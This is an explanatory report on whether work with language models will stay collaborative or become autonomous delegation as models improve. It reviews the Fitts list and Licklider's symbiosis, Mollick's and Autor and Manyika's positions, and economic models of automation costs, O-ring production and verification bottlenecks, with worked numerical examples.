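# Human–AI collaboration or autonomous AI: how work divides between machine output and human judgement as models improve

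## What the question is and what would count as an answer

In human–AI collaboration, a person and an artificial intelligence system make one product together through repeated exchanges. Autonomous AI completes work with little or no human input or approval. Both descriptions now fit large language models, which are computer programs trained on vast amounts of text and used to draft letters, write software and prepare reports. Researchers, managers and the companies that build these models disagree about whether, as the models improve, people will work more closely with them, hand them whole jobs, or drop out of the process.

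A language model can work as a chatbot, which answers one message at a time, or as an agent, which uses tools such as a web browser or a place to run code to take a series of actions towards a goal. Someone who asks a chatbot for a paragraph, objects to it and asks again is collaborating. Delegating means assigning a whole task and receiving the result with little input in between, as when someone gives an agent a folder of sales figures and comes back an hour later for the finished report. Studies of usage records call collaboration "augmentation" and delegation "automation".

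In this debate, judgement means deciding what is wanted, which option is better and what counts as good enough. Accountability means having to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. One can exist without the other. For example, a manager who signs a report without reading it is accountable for it but has exercised almost no judgement on it.

### Fitts and Licklider

People were dividing work by comparing humans with machines before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. In 1951 ten psychologists advised the US Air Navigation Development Board on the future of air traffic control. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), included a list that engineers still cite. The psychologists wrote that people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving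 patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at quick and forceful control movements, routine repetition, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once.

The psychologists put judgement in the human column because they saw it as the ability to draw on experiences that resemble the present case without matching it, and they knew of no machine that could do this. People were necessary to the extent that designers failed to reduce the work to preset procedures. The psychologists also warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future".

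de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a good approximation and restate it as a rule: automate a function if the machine surpasses the person at it, and otherwise leave it alone. Read that way, the list promises people nothing permanent. They keep whatever machines do worse, and the human column shortens as machines improve. Fitts himself saw this. In a 1962 article that de Winter and Dodou quote, Fitts argued that failure to build a machine as good as a person at some function only shows ignorance of how people perform it, and called the attempt to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". Other critics objected to the comparison itself. On their view, a new machine changes what the people around it are good and bad at, so there are no fixed strengths to compare.

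The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider started from partnership instead. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he borrowed a biological term for two unlike organisms living in close dependence, such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. He expected people to set goals, form hypotheses, choose criteria and evaluate results, while computers did the "routinizable" work in between. In 1957 he had logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting figures into comparable form. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but it explains why he expected so much from handing the clerical work to a machine.

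Licklider wrote that human–computer symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm", and he was willing to concede the distant future of thinking to machines alone. He took the length of the interim from a military study group, which estimated that machines would not do much significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left about five years to develop symbiosis and 15 years to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". Counting from 1965, the interim had lasted 61 years by 2026. In *Licklider 1960*, a set of notes on the essay, the AI researcher Karpathy (2023) also reads it as describing a period of amplified human intelligence that may be transient, yet long enough to be worth planning for.

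Licklider also distinguished symbiosis from the mere presence of a person in the process, a distinction that tends to get lost in current debate. In some large systems of the 1950s, he noted, the remaining operators mainly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped", so he did not call these systems symbiotic.

### Today's positions

Many writers expect collaboration to deepen. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, tell managers that mixed teams of people and AI systems will be the most successful. *Towards AI as Colleagues* (2025) describes models moving from tools towards partners as they grow more capable, and *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) uses Licklider's word "symbiosis" for an increasingly intertwined relationship. In scientific research, *AI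 for Auto-Research* (2026) finds that the most reliable arrangement is for the machine to help with drafting, feedback and presentation while researchers keep control of the argument and responsibility for it.

Some reasons for this position would hold up better than others as models improve. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, a survey by Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), gives three grounds for doubting full autonomy: models state falsehoods, they struggle with long and complicated tasks, and autonomous action brings safety and ethical risks, including gaps in accountability. The first two are defects that developers are working to remove, so an argument for human involvement that rests on them weakens with each improvement. Better output alone does not close the accountability gap.

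Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, is the best-known writer to have moved from expecting collaboration to expecting delegation. In his 2024 book *Co-Intelligence*, Mollick described working back and forth with a chatbot, correcting it and adding one's own knowledge. By September 2025, in *On Working with Wizards*, he described the user's role as prompting, waiting and verifying where possible, though working back and forth still often beat the machine alone. On 4 June 2026, in *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, Mollick (2026) associated the older style with chatbots and earlier models, and pointed out that AI companies had aimed at highly autonomous systems all along. Mollick (2026) put the change most plainly on 30 June in *The twilight of the chatbots*, writing that work is "increasingly about assigning work to agents, rather than working together with chatbots".

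Mollick bases part of his case on how long agents can now work unattended. The research group Epoch found that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone for 14 hours, built a software package that would have taken human engineers between 2 and 17 weeks. But Mollick says that co-intelligence remains "common and useful", that the user becomes something like a manager, and that people with more experience of a subject get better results from agents working in it.

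Some of the disagreement is over what "collaboration" means. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes workers who delegate to teams of agents and then manage and monitor them, and calls this a new form of collaboration. The arrangement is very close to the one Mollick describes. Zou and colleagues list delegation as a subtype of collaboration. This report uses the word more narrowly, to mean a shared piece of work and repeated exchanges. In that sense, the people in both accounts are collaborating less than they did with chatbots.

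A different view is that the outcome depends on what people build. In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, the economist Autor and the Google executive Manyika (2025) separate automation tools, which work without oversight, from collaboration tools, which need a skilled user. Their example is the cockpit. An autopilot flies the aircraft until it cannot, then returns control to a crew who may be startled and out of practice, as happened on Air France Flight 447 in 2009 after ice blocked the airspeed sensors. A heads-up display projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight but never takes the controls, so the pilot stays in practice and faces no sudden handover. Airlines have found fewer tail strikes and tyre blowouts when pilots land with these displays than with automatic landing systems.

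Autor and Manyika grant that collaboration has no value in itself, since nobody wants to help steer a lift. Their argument applies while a machine is good but still needs a human fail-safe, and in August 2025 they expected that to remain true of AI for most of the next decade. The 2026 results on long unattended tasks suggest that AI is progressing faster than they forecast, at least in software. Their design argument does not depend on the date, but it will cover less work if full automation arrives sooner. The choice is also not all or nothing. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) allows that one task may need an audit, another a conversation and another no person at all, and *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that a firm may find full automation possible but not worth paying for.

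### Machine throughput, human judgement

A common proposal is that machines supply throughput, the quantity of output produced in a given time, while people judge the output and take responsibility for it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) argues that the human role should shift from throughput towards judgement, verification and oversight. It reports that experiments point towards this shift but labour-market data barely show it. Verification means checking whether an output is correct or meets its specification. It is narrower than evaluation, which means judging whether the output is good and worth using.

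Margondai and colleagues also split judgement into setting preferences, which means knowing what one wants and what would count as success, and competence at verification, which means being able to tell whether one got it. They see no obvious reason why using AI should erode the ability to set preferences. But verification is a skill, and they suspect that it fades without practice, in which case a person's approval becomes "a signature on someone else's work".

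The proposal closely resembles Licklider's division, but it fits less well with what Fitts and colleagues advised in 1951. They thought people were poor monitors, who tend to get bored and inattentive when little happens, and recommended that machines monitor people. Reading a report is more active than watching a radar screen for a rare fault, so their objection only partly applies. It is strongest where the machine is nearly always right and the checker has little to find.

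### How to tell whether collaboration is deepening

"Deepening" can refer to at least three quantities:

- **Minutes per unit:** the human time spent on each piece of output.
- **Decision share:** the fraction of the decisions behind each piece that a person makes.
- **Removal loss:** the quality of the work with the person minus its quality without.

Suppose an analyst spends 120 minutes a day on reports and finishes 4 with the help of a chatbot. A year later, the analyst has agents and finishes 40 in the same 120 minutes. A time sheet would show no change, but the human attention per report has fallen from 120 ÷ 4 = 30 minutes to 120 ÷ 40 = 3.

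To use invented figures for decisions as well, each report might involve 20 choices about its question, sources, structure, wording and conclusions, of which the analyst used to make 15 and now makes 2.

| | 4 reports | 40 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Human minutes in total | 120 | 120 |
| Human minutes per report | 30 | 3 |
| Decisions by the analyst, per report | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Decision share | 75% | 10% |
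| Decisions by the analyst in total | 60 | 80 |

The analyst makes more decisions a day than before, but a much smaller share of all the decisions made. In a survey, the analyst could truthfully report being busier with AI than ever and having more responsibility.

None of these figures determines the removal loss. If the early chatbot's draft would have scored 50 out of 100 alone and scored 80 after the analyst's work, the loss was 30 points. If the later agent scores 85 alone and 87 after three minutes of review, the loss is 2. But if one of the forty reports contains an error that would lose the firm a client, and the analyst catches it, removing the analyst would lose that client even though the average score would hardly change. An analyst who spends half an hour reading every line and improves nothing has high minutes per unit and a removal loss of zero. The loss can even be negative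 if the analyst overrules output that was right.

It also matters which of the analyst's contributions is removed. The reports may be just as good without the analyst's final check, but if the analyst no longer chooses what to report on, the result may be forty fluent reports on questions that don't matter to anyone. Decision share has a similar problem, because some decisions matter more than others. *From Prompts to Context* (2026) addresses this by grading AI as a tool, a partner or an autonomous agent according to who specifies the task, who takes the initiative while it runs and who shapes the intermediate choices. Those criteria are probably a better guide than a raw count.

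The positions imply different patterns in these quantities. If collaboration is deepening in the full sense, minutes per unit and decision share should hold steady or rise as models improve, and the removal loss should stay large. Mollick's account implies that minutes per unit and decision share fall, but it is compatible with a large removal loss, since a good manager can greatly improve the result while doing little of the work. If AI can do without people, the removal loss must be near zero or negative, even when the choice of goals is counted. If Autor and Manyika are right, the quantities should differ between tools with different designs, even when the models are equally capable.

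### What each kind of evidence can measure

Controlled experiments come closest to measuring the removal loss if they compare people working with AI against both AI alone and people alone. Their results hold for the task and model tested. Margondai and colleagues caution that the largest pooled analysis mostly covers experiments that predate current language models and often used simple classification software. Experimenters also usually decide who does what, so their experiments show little about how much work people would hand over to AI if they could choose.

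Tests of AI working alone measure quality without the person, which is only half of what is needed to calculate the removal loss. They can overstate that quality because models may have seen the answers in training, and because a system that succeeds half the time is far from one that a firm can leave unattended. The tests also leave out the human work of deciding what to ask for, since someone has already written the task and set the pass mark. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that researchers should change how they evaluate AI because AI ought to work with people.

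The history of fields in which machines caught up with people is long enough to show whether partnership lasted after the machine became stronger, and for how long. But these fields are not a representative sample, because machines tend to catch up first where success is easy to score, and much office work has no clear measure of success.

Usage records, the logs of what people type to a model and what it returns, show fairly well what people delegate and who made which choices during the exchange. They don't record what happens afterwards, such as whether the user rewrites the answer, checks it against a source or throws it away. The finished product doesn't supply this missing information, since a reader often cannot tell from an essay whether the model polished it or wrote it.

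Workplace data can include the number of outputs and the time people spend reviewing them, so they are the natural source for review minutes per unit. A fall from 30 minutes to 3 could mean that the output needs less checking, or that it has outgrown the firm's review capacity, which is the amount that the available people can check properly in the time they have. Studies of human checking help to separate the two explanations. In these studies, researchers plant known errors and count how many of them the participants find. The studies measure verification but not preference-setting, and volunteers may be more alert than an employee reading the fortieth report of the day.

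Law and incident records are evidence about accountability, which none of the three quantities measures. They show whom courts, regulators and employers held responsible after something went wrong. Incident records omit failures that nobody noticed, and a rule requiring a human signature does not prove that the signer improved anything.

Labour-market data cover the most people but give the least detail about individual tasks. They can show whether employment and pay are changing in occupations exposed to AI, but those changes may have other causes. Margondai and colleagues note that a fall in hiring for junior software jobs may also reflect interest rates or earlier overhiring. The field data they reviewed covered only the first two years of adoption, while general-purpose technologies have historically taken decades to spread.

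## Economic models of when people stay in the process

A firm has a reason to keep a person in the process when the person's improvement to the work is worth more than the person costs. The removal loss, which is how much worse the work gets without the person, measures only the improvement. Economists also consider wages and the price of machines to work out what a cost-cutting firm would do as machines get better. Much depends on whether a machine complements human work by raising its value or substitutes for it by replacing it. One machine can do both within a single job.

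### Prediction and judgement

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, study what happens when machines get better at prediction, which means estimating an unknown fact, such as whether a borrower will repay. Judgement has a narrow sense here: working out how good or bad each result would be for whoever is deciding. Prediction and judgement are the two inputs to the standard formula for a decision under uncertainty:

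expected value of an action = sum over all possible states of (probability of the state × payoff of the action in that state)

The machine supplies the probabilities and the person supplies the payoffs. Judgement is costly because someone has to think about each state separately.

An invented example shows how better prediction can make judgement more valuable. A company can stay with its present supplier, which is worth 10, or switch. Demand next year is equally likely to be high or low. In each case, switching is equally likely to be worth 20 or −20, and the company can find out which only by thinking carefully about that case.

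| | No judgement | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 10 | 12.5 |
| Perfect forecast | 10 | 15 |

Without judgement, switching looks worth 0 on average, so the company stays put and earns 10 whether or not it has a forecast. With judgement but no forecast, it switches only if switching pays in both states. That happens one time in four, so it expects ¼ × 20 + ¾ × 10 = 12.5. With both judgement and a forecast, it switches whenever switching pays in the coming state, which is half the time, and expects 15. The forecast therefore doubles the value of judgement from 2.5 to 5.

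Better prediction makes other kinds of judgement less valuable. Someone facing a 50 per cent chance of rain has to weigh the nuisance of carrying an umbrella against the discomfort of getting wet. With a perfect forecast, they no longer have to, because nearly everyone wants an umbrella when it rains and nobody wants one when it's dry.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that prediction and judgement are complements as long as judgement is not too difficult. They find that in complex settings, the effect of better prediction depends heavily on whether it lets a machine make the decision itself. A case with 20 yes-or-no features has more than a million possible states. People can leave the process if they can work out the payoffs in advance and write them into a rule. Otherwise, someone has to wait for the prediction and judge the state that came up.

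As AI becomes more capable, then, people still have to judge the payoffs that nobody can specify beforehand. It is unclear how many such payoffs there are. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of answers, which makes some preferences something a model can predict. Preferences are harder to predict when people have not yet formed them or disagree about them.

### Paying for the last points of accuracy

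Better prediction costs money, and *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, by Li, Thompson and colleagues, puts that cost at the centre. A firm has a task made up of many small decisions, such as whether an X-ray looks normal. It chooses how accurate an AI system to build, and its total cost is

C = [δ(1 − r) + (1 − δ)] × wτY + κ

The term wτY is the wage bill if people do everything. It multiplies the wage (w) by the time per decision (τ) and the number of decisions (Y). δ is the share of the work that this kind of AI could do, r is the part of that share that the system takes over, and κ is the cost of building and running the system. A more accurate system raises r, which saves wages, but it also raises κ. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, because each extra batch of data or computing yields a smaller improvement.

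To get from accuracy to labour saved, Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of how much uncertainty remains before someone knows the answer:

r = (H_task − H_AI) ÷ (H_task − H_req), up to a maximum of 1

H_task is the uncertainty at the start, H_AI is what remains after the machine has run, and H_req is what remains when a typical worker has finished. If a task starts at 6 units of uncertainty, the machine reduces it to 2 and a worker would reduce it to 1, the machine has done (6 − 2) ÷ (6 − 1) = 80 per cent of the work. The formula assumes that human time is proportional to the uncertainty left to resolve. Psychologists have found that reaction times in choice tasks rise in step with entropy, but this is weak evidence for tasks that take hours.

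Li and colleagues estimated the cost curve from experiments with image-recognition systems. For sorting pictures into two classes, a small system replaced 80.4 per cent of the labour. A system with 4 times the data, 5 times the training steps and 20 times the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) replaced 91.1 per cent. For 500 classes, the same expansion raised the share of labour replaced from 35.1 to 75.1 per cent.

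Suppose a task costs a firm $100,000 a year in wages. A system that does 80 per cent of it costs $30,000, and one that does all of it costs $90,000. With the partial system, the firm spends $50,000 in total, including $20,000 in remaining wages, so it keeps a person on the task. If ten identical firms share the development cost, each spends $23,000 on partial automation, including wages, or $9,000 on full automation. Each firm then automates the whole task, even though the machine is no more capable than before.

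The estimates show the same pattern. Li and colleagues applied the formula to 420 visual tasks in the US economy. They set the required accuracy using a survey of 3,778 people who knew the occupations. The table shows how much of the automatable visual work, measured by pay, would be worth automating.

| Who shares one system | Partial automation | Full automation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single firm | 8.4% | 2.4% | 10.8% |
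| The whole economy | 3.8% | 95.8% | 99.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome and not just a stage on the way to full automation. The single-firm row supports this conclusion, but the economy-wide row counts against it. They describe economy-wide sharing as an upper bound and note that specialised services for particular industries mostly do not exist yet. But they also note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already charge per use for access to language models. Language models therefore look closer to the economy-wide row, although a firm may still have to pay to adapt one to its own work.

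Where partial automation survives, people may have little left to do. With systems shared across an industry group, the partly automated tasks were on average 93.4 per cent automated. Li and colleagues call this collaboration, but the machine goes first and a person handles what remains, without repeated exchange between them.

The formula also gives a machine that only partly automates a task full credit for the uncertainty it removes. Autor and Manyika argue, however, that a tool which tries to automate a task and falls short also makes a bad collaboration tool, because it interferes with the expert who has to step in. If so, the formula overstates the savings from such tools, and firms face a sharper choice between removing the person and building a different sort of tool. The calculation also holds wages and computing prices fixed, but cheaper computing lowers κ and, other things equal,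 favours full automation.

### When one weak task spoils the product

Li and colleagues treat each task separately, so automating one has no effect on the value of the others. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, drop that assumption. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and the economist Michael Kremer first used it in 1993 for production in which one bad step can ruin everything. In such work the qualities of the tasks multiply. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the mechanics. If a job has n tasks and machines do k of them,

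output = θᵏ × (a × h ÷ (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where θ is the quality of the machine's work, h is the worker's time and a is the quality that the worker produces per unit of time. The worker splits the available time evenly over the tasks that are left.

If an analyst has four tasks and one day (n = 4, h = 1) and a = 4, spending a quarter of a day on each task gives each a quality of 1, and output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If machines take over two tasks at quality 1, the analyst can spend half a day on each of the other two. Their quality rises to 2, and output quadruples to 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, even though the machines are no better than the analyst was. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. Even if the machines did their two tasks at half the analyst's original quality, output would still be 1. If machines at quality 1 take all four tasks, output is also 1.

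The outcome changes as the machines improve:

| Machine quality (θ) | Output, two tasks automated | Output, three automated | Output, all four automated | Most that the analyst adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 36 | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| 4 | 64 | 256 | 256 | 0 |

The removal loss, shown in the last column, rises from 3 to 27, then drops to zero when the machine matches what the analyst could do with a whole day on a single task. The analyst's share of the value falls throughout, from 75 per cent of output to 50, then 25, then zero. So an analyst could become steadily more valuable, and see pay rise, while machines were taking over the job. A firm that also counts the wage would let the analyst go somewhat before the last row.

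Gans and Goldfarb also derive, more generally, that firms may automate tasks in bundles even when the machines improve smoothly, because automating one task changes the return to automating the next. Imas argues that if it costs $10 million to automate a task, a firm has much more reason to spend the money when that task is the last one a person does than when 19 others remain, because only automating the last task saves the whole wage. As the last human task becomes more valuable, the reward for automating it also rises.

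When each worker produces more value, employment can rise or fall depending on demand. In Imas's example, ten people make one calculator each per day and then learn to make ten each. The firm needs only one person if customers want no more calculators than before, but it hires more people if lower prices bring in enough new customers.

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans applies the argument to a May 2026 remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that when 90 per cent of a job is automated, everyone does the other 10 per cent. Gans thinks this can happen where the remaining tasks are the ones that limit quality, as when a lawyer spends less time on documents and more on strategy. But he warns that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the firm then has an alternative to the worker.

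The focus mechanism works only if extra human time keeps improving the work. Someone who has already checked a letter twice will add little with a third reading, and in jobs like that the last column would rise less. The arithmetic also assumes that the firm can hand over any task independently of the others. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, analyse jobs as sequences of steps in which a machine can do several neighbouring steps without a break. The cheapest arrangement may then give the machine a step that a person does better, because the step sits in the middle of a chain. They find that, in practice, AI is more likely to perform a step when it also performs the neighbouring ones. A small human advantage may therefore not be enough to keep a person involved.

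### Experts, novices and machines

In many firms, junior staff handle what they can and pass the hard cases up. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to a standard model of such firms. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, gives a compact version. Each person has knowledge z, the fraction of problems that the person can solve. A worker who fails asks a more knowledgeable solver, and each request takes up a fraction h of the solver's time. Since workers fail on a share 1 − z of their problems, one solver can support

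n = 1 ÷ [h × (1 − z)]

workers. AI agents can fill either role. Suppose that agents do the first attempt, that h is 0.1, and that a human expert can solve 95 per cent of problems. If the agents solve 50 per cent alone, the expert can support 20 of them and raises the number of solved problems from 10 to 19. If they solve 90 per cent, the expert can support 100 and raises the number from 90 to 95. Human time per problem has fallen to a fifth, and the expert's contribution has fallen from 9 problems to 5. There is no late peak of the kind in the O-ring example. An expert who could solve everything would add 10 problems in both cases, which helps to explain why the most knowledgeable people do well for so long.

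Ide and Talamàs find that who gains from AI depends on how much it knows and whether it is autonomous, meaning that it can take on problems itself as well as advise people. Autonomous AI at the level of a junior worker pushes people out of routine work and into problem-solving. The least knowledgeable lose, because they compete with the machines and get help from less able colleagues than before. Autonomous AI at the level of a problem-solver pushes some former problem-solvers back into routine work, while the least and the most knowledgeable gain. AI that can only advise helps the least knowledgeable most, but total output is lower than with autonomous AI.

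Garicano adds the supply of computing as a factor. A computer can replace a person only if there is no more valuable use for it, so people's place in the process depends on whether computing power or worthwhile problems run out first.

| | Who earns the income | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| Computing is scarce | Owners of computing, and people who save it | Everyone has work |
| Computing is abundant and AI is autonomous | Mostly owners of the scarce problems | Those who know less than the AI lose their jobs |
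| Computing is abundant but each problem needs a person | People | Everyone has work, and wages bunch together |

Better AI therefore removes people from the process only in the middle row, where fewer people know more than the machine as it improves. In Garicano's version, even that outcome is avoidable. Entrepreneurs can create new problems for AI to solve, at a "packaging cost" C that covers specifying the job, supplying data and verifying the result. If C is below z_AI, the value the AI can produce on its own, they keep creating problems until computing is scarce again. The price of computing is then z_AI − C, and people earn wages because their work saves computing. With z_AI = 0.8 and C = 0.3, the price is 0.5. If C rises to 0.8, the price is zero and the less knowledgeable are out of work.

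This leaves open whether people will do the packaging. An agent that wrote its own specifications would lower C and, by Garicano's arithmetic, support wages elsewhere, but it would also leave people with one less task in that process.

### Whether the direction is a choice

How autonomous AI becomes depends partly on how engineers design it and how governments regulate it. Unger and Narayanan, an economist and a computer scientist, argued in October 2026 that society could therefore choose collaboration. They accept that automation is sometimes good, but they object that AI research puts too much effort into automating everything, partly because of economic incentives and partly because of the culture of computer science.

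Unger and Narayanan propose working on problems that developers of autonomous systems tend to neglect. One is building "white box" agents, which would show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties in a form users could act on. They argue that if coding agents produced only finished programs and no readable source code, programmers would have nothing to work on and the agents would replace them. Many professions are close to that position, because there is no public record of how their members get from a blank page to a finished product. Unger and Narayanan also want agents fast enough for real conversation, since you can at best delegate to someone who leaves the room for 20 minutes after every question. And they want people to be able to steer an agent continually while it works, instead of delegating to it.

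The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made a related argument about power in *The Turing Trap* (2022). The title refers to Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a human being. Brynjolfsson argued that machines built to imitate people become substitutes for them, and that workers who are easy to replace lose bargaining power. The trap is that they then lose the political influence they would need to change course. He argued that people remain indispensable, and can claim a share of the gains, when machines extend what they can do. He thought that technologists, executives and policymakers all had too much incentive to automate, and pointed out that the United States taxed labour more heavily than capital. *Notes on a World with Generative AI* (Askitas, 2025) attributes a similar complaint to Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, that using Turing's test as a yardstick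 treats people as the thing to replace.

Firms that want to keep people in the process still have to compete. If a rival can produce the same report without paying an analyst, a firm that keeps one out of principle has to charge more or earn less. Each economic model adds a reason to automate. Sharing development costs makes full automation cheaper, eliminating the last human task brings the largest gain, and Ide and Talamàs find that limiting AI to an advisory role lowers output.

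Unger and Narayanan answer that a small but growing number of businesses are turning to collaboration after disappointing attempts at full automation. But all four economic models imply that removing people too early will give disappointing results, so these failures show little about what firms will do with better agents. The records needed for white-box agents would also help developers train autonomous ones, and Unger and Narayanan note that companies are collecting these records for that purpose.

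Still, design can matter a good deal. In the O-ring formula, a good collaborative tool raises a, the quality of human work per unit of time. If it doubled the analyst's a from 4 to 8, a machine would have to reach 8 before the analyst stopped adding anything. But the same advances in AI that improve the tool probably also raise θ, the quality of the machine alone. Better design would then delay that point, perhaps by a long time, but would not determine whether it eventually comes. The point about competition is less of a problem for Brynjolfsson's argument, which concerns what is good for society rather than what is profitable for a firm. His argument gives governments a reason to change the incentives, for instance through taxes, though Ide and Talamàs's result suggests that limits on autonomy would reduce output.

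### Whether any task stays out of reach

In each of the four models, people stay because there is something machines cannot do, or cannot do cheaply enough: specify the payoffs, supply the last points of accuracy, match a focused worker on the final task, or do without the human act that a problem requires. Economists have to assume whether such a task will always exist, because the answer cannot be derived from the formulas.

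The economists Jones and Tonetti show that when tasks are strong enough complements, total output is only as large as the output of the scarcest task, even with an infinite amount of everything else. If machines could never do that task, the economy would still depend on people however good machines became at the rest. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, derive conditions under which an economy ends up partly or fully automated. Even in the fully automated case, the share of tasks that people perform shrinks slowly in the long run.

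Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can do all valuable work with a finite amount of computing, and that computing power grows without limit. As a result, machines eventually take part in every task that growth depends on. People can still earn more on average than before, because their work saves computing that has other uses, but their wage can't exceed the cost of the computing that would replace them. As computing grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

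This may take a long time. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all existing computers together equal 1,000 to 100,000 brains. On those figures, computing would stay scarce for years. But nobody knows how much computing a machine needs to do a job as well as a person, and it may not have to imitate a brain.

Some tasks might also stay human because people believe that a human being ought to exercise the judgement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What Will Remain for People to Do* describes these "moral limits" and discusses how long they will hold as AI becomes more capable. Restrepo doubts that they are absolute. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a system could match the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. His argument is less persuasive for a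 defendant who wants a person to pass sentence than for a patient who wants to get well. Restrepo lists judicial work among the tasks that may not hold back growth and could therefore stay human, though the cost of computing would still cap the wage.

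## Economic models of checking as the scarce input

Several economic models published in 2026 assume that producing work becomes very cheap, while deciding what is wanted and checking the results still take human time. In these models, reliable output can grow only as fast as people can specify and check it. This is the theory behind the proposal that machines supply throughput and people supply judgement.

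### A ceiling on the speed-up

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, borrows from Amdahl's law, a rule about computers. Extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can be split among them, so the part that has to run in sequence limits the whole. Liang treats a task as a series of decisions. A share v of them are "novel", which means that the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants and the person has to decide. If agents do everything else N times as fast as a person would,

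speed-up = 1 ÷ [v + (1 − v) ÷ N]

However fast the agents become, the speed-up cannot exceed 1 ÷ v.

| Decisions that need a person | Agents 10 times as fast | Agents 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 2% | 8.5 times | 33.6 times | 50 times |

Liang uses the 10 per cent case to explain Dario Amodei's forecast that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. The 10 per cent is an assumption. A maximum speedup of 10 times would reduce the century to ten years, the slow end of the forecast.

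Total human effort in the model also includes checking the output, correcting it and dividing the task into pieces. Liang assumes that each of these grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so a task with twice as many decisions takes twice the human effort. Better agents reduce the effort per decision, but the total stops growing with the task only if every component falls to zero. Liang concedes that this result is "essentially bookkeeping", since it follows directly from the assumptions.

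The effort per decision matters more for the future of collaboration, and Liang's model allows it to shrink to almost nothing. In the simulations, it was 1.05 units when the agent could infer none of what the person wanted, 0.15 when it could infer 90 per cent and 0.06 when it could infer 99 per cent. Total human effort still rose in proportion to the size of the task, but the effort per decision had fallen by 94 per cent.

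So the dispute is about whether v falls as models improve. Liang accepts that it does for familiar kinds of work, because fewer decisions are new to an agent that has seen many similar tasks. The argument that v has a floor is that people discover some of their preferences only when they see a proposal. Someone might ask an agent to turn $10,000 into an app that earns $100,000 a year and think the goal complete, but they would still have to decide whether to accept an app that is legally dubious or one that collapses after six months.

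Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail if agents learn during a task. Suppose the first decision always needs a person, the second has a one-in-two chance of needing one, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on. A task of 1,000 decisions would need a person about 7 times, and a task of a million only about 14 times.

Reliability also affects how often people have to step in. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 100 steps without error only 37 per cent of the time. For an 80 per cent chance of no errors between checks, a person has to check every 4 steps if the agent is 95 per cent reliable, every 22 steps at 99 per cent and every 223 steps at 99.9 per cent. Liang treats this as a reason for human effort to persist, because each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, takes about as much engineering as the last. But by the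 same formula, each extra nine lets the person check about a tenth as often. People would have as much checking to do only if the tasks grew about as quickly as the agents improved.

### The cost of doing and the cost of verifying

Liang's model has no prices. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for each task as AI approaches artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning systems that can work autonomously across many kinds of task:

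cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × accumulated knowledge)

cost to verify = wage × feedback time ÷ experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether the work was right, from milliseconds for a program that won't compile to years for an investment in a start-up. The formula includes it because Catalini and colleagues use "verification" to mean both checking a result and being accountable for it until its correctness is known. Experienced people can foresee an outcome sooner, which lowers the cost of verification, but they also charge more. If an expert works twice as fast as a colleague but is paid three times as much per hour, the expert's verification costs 50% more.

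A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than the wage. It verifies the result only if that costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for safety. This gives four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

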